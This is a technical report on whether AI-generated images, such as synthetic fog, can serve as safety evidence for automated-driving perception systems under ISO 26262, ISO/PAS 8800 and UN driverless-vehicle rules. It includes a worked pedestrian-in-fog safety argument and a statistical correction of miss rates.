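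ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI, and ISO already lists it for revision too. It gives principles instead of detailed requirements because AI applications are so varied. Each project is expected to build its own assurance argument, which links a safety claim to its evidence. According to the simulation company Ansys, the suggested test methods include "synthetic test case generation", and the properties to consider for a dataset include representativeness and fidelity. Synthetic tests are therefore acceptable in principle.

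*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a traffic-sign detector. The detector must find stop signs on the car's path in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of a sign. The data must represent every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. With three or four levels of each, there are up to 1,728 combinations. The example has about 52,000 photographs in 43 classes, or roughly 1,200 per class, which is too few to show every sign in every combination.

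The developers in the example fill the shortfall with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. They inspect a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. Hawkins gives no sample size or pass mark. If the developers inspected 100 images and found no faults, up to 3 per cent of the whole set could still be faulty, at 95 per cent confidence. That is large compared with the 5 per cent of frames that the detector may miss. The requirements that Hawkins restates do not include comparing the detector's results on generated rain with its results on real rain.

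People who took no part in development assemble a separate dataset for verification. It includes synthetic fog because real photographs of some difficult combinations aren't available. The chosen detector meets its accuracy target up to a haze level of 0.5, but Hawkins doesn't convert this level into a visibility in metres. A tester would need that conversion to decide what real fog the car may drive in.

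### When a generator needs qualification

Part 8 of ISO 26262 (2018) has a clause on confidence in software tools. Engineers first consider whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it could, they judge how likely other checks are to prevent or catch the malfunction. They then assign the tool one of three confidence levels. Only tools at the two higher levels need qualification.

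An image generator can hide a detector's error, even though it adds no code to the car. If it draws fog too thin, the detector passes a test that it would fail in real fog. The generator's classification therefore depends on its use. If passes on generated images count as safety evidence, the generator can fail to detect an error and probably needs qualification, unless other checks are very likely to reveal its mistakes. A poor generator mostly wastes engineers' time if they only use its images to choose scenes for a test track and no safety claim relies on those passes. The same reasoning applies to a vision-language judge, which can hide an error by discarding a genuine failure.

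ISO 26262 accepts four kinds of evidence for qualifying a tool: a record of earlier use, an assessment of the tool's development process, validation of the tool, and development according to a safety standard. A record of earlier use counts only if the tool's version and use are comparable, so an online image editor's record can stop counting whenever the provider updates the model. Few developers of general-purpose generators are likely to follow a safety standard or document their process to the level an assessor expects.

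That leaves validation, which tests the tool against a specification. The definition of a programming language specifies what a compiler should do, but nothing comparable exists for the prompt "add fog", so the tester has to write one. It might require, for example, that visibility be 100 metres and that no person disappear or move.

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in tools for developing AI, but according to its scope statement, it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI methods. An image generator therefore seems to fall under the general duty to justify confidence in a tool, without specific guidance on how to do so for a learned tool.

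### Credibility rules for simulation

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, and Part 4 of its Annex III deals with the credibility of virtual tools. According to Validas' *Digital Twin Qualification*, this part requires models and simulations to represent real-world conditions reliably and accurately. UN Regulation 171, on systems that assist a human driver, has a similar annex on the "virtual toolchain" (text on EUR-Lex). dSPACE's *Digital homologation* explains that manufacturers compare measurements from virtual tests with real ones under that regulation. Both companies sell services or products in this field, but their accounts agree that a virtual test needs support from real data.

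In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The version for countries that approve vehicle types is UN Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations. A matching technical regulation covers countries outside that system, including the United States and China. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules take effect roughly one month after adoption, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official of the responsible working party expects January 2027. The official's date is probably more reliable.

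The rules require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria. But as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on fixed test methods with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment, proposed shortly before the vote, that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain.

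A diffusion model that repaints a simulator's camera images is presumably part of the toolchain, so these duties would also apply to it. They are easier to meet for a physics simulator, because its developers can check the tyre model against braking tests and the camera model against photographs of a test chart, then trace a discrepancy to an equation or a setting. The individual weights of a diffusion model cannot be interpreted this way, so developers can compare only its output with reality, and a good match on one foggy street is weak evidence of a good match on another. As with developers' world models, a diffusion model's limitations are also harder to list, because it returns a picture for almost any prompt.

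More guidance may follow. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN reference document on AI is due in June 2027, and that a workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones did not resolve how to define credibility levels or treat uncertainty.

### A safety argument for pedestrians in fog

A carmaker's claim that its detector finds pedestrians in fog is too vague to test, because anyone would miss a pedestrian in thick enough fog. A testable version, modelled on Hawkins's stop-sign requirement, would be that in daytime fog with visibility of at least 100 metres, the detector finds pedestrians in the car's path in 95 per cent of frames taken within 40 metres of them.

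Paired edits are the most suitable generated images for this claim, since people have already marked the pedestrian in the original photograph. The carmaker takes 2,000 clear photographs from the car's own camera, each from a different scene, and uses a generator to add fog. The detector misses the pedestrian in 60 of the edited versions, or 3 per cent. The carmaker must write down its assumptions and find evidence for each before this result can support the claim.

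| Assumption | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The photographs represent the people and roads the car will meet | A comparison with the operational design domain, including children and people using wheelchairs |
| The fog has the stated density | Measurements of contrast at known distances |
| The pedestrian is still present, visible and in the same place | Human checks on random samples of passes, failures and discarded images |
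| The generator adds nothing else that affects the detector | Regeneration of the same photographs without fog |
| The judge's error rates are known | Human labels on a random sample of candidate failures and passes |
| The detector has not learned this generator's style of fog | Records showing that the generator made none of the training images |
| The generator has not changed since these checks | Stored weights, settings and random seeds, and a repeat run on reference images |
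| The detector reacts to generated fog as it does to real fog | Matched photographs of the same scenes in real fog |

Contrast can be measured because uniform daytime fog follows a simple law. An object with contrast $C_0$ against the sky in clear air has, at distance $d$, a contrast of

$$C(d) = C_0\,e^{-\beta d}$$

where $\beta$ is the density of the fog. Visibility is usually taken as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, which is about $3/\beta$. With a visibility of 100 metres, an object 40 metres away should keep 30 per cent of its contrast. If it keeps 50 per cent in the generated image, the fog at that point corresponds to a visibility of about 170 metres, and the test is too easy. A generator that spreads an even grey veil over the picture would fail this check, because near objects would lose as much contrast as distant ones.

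The assumption about training images follows from Hawkins's rule that verification should be independent of development. If the same generator added fog to the training set, the detector may have learned to work in that generator's fog but not in real fog. Similarly, the classifier trained on generated images improved mainly on ImageNet-D.

The last assumption in the table is the hardest to support, and passing the other checks doesn't establish it. Fog with the right contrast may still lack the blur or sensor noise of a real foggy photograph. Without matched photographs, the carmaker can claim only that the detector finds pedestrians in this generator's fog.

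### Finding faults and estimating a rate

A search for faults needs far fewer assumptions. If the detector repeatedly misses people in grey coats whom reviewers can see plainly, the developers have a scenario to recreate in real fog. It doesn't matter how often the generator produces grey coats or how many of its other images are bad. In the terms of ISO 21448, an unknown scenario becomes a known one, which the manufacturer has to evaluate. The manufacturer could then retrain the detector or restrict driving in fog. Siemens likewise lists finding challenging scenarios for real-world tests and providing statistical confidence as separate purposes of virtual testing.

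An estimated failure rate depends on every row of the table. Suppose the carmaker stages 100 more scenes with a dummy as the pedestrian, photographs each in clear air and in real fog, and uses the generator to add fog to the clear photographs. The detector misses the dummy in 7 scenes with real fog and 4 with generated fog, but only 2 scenes are missed in both versions. Prediction-powered inference adds the difference of 3 percentage points to the original 3 per cent. The corrected miss rate is 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 11 per cent, so the evidence doesn't establish the claim.

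The 2,000 generated images also contributed almost nothing to this estimate. Its standard error is 2.7 points, while the 100 photographs of real fog alone give 7 per cent with a standard error of 2.6 points. If the 4 scenes missed in generated fog had all been among the 7 missed in real fog, the standard error would have fallen to 1.7 points. Generated images make a rate more precise only when the detector tends to fail on the same scenes in both the real and generated versions.

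If an acceptance criterion is set in accidents per kilometre, the carmaker also needs to know how often the car meets pedestrians in fog. If this happens once every 10,000 kilometres, and the system never detects the pedestrian in 1 per cent of these encounters, it misses one person per million kilometres. If such encounters are twice as common, it misses one every 500,000. The carmaker has to get this frequency from traffic and weather records, because the tester chooses how many foggy images to include in a generated test set.
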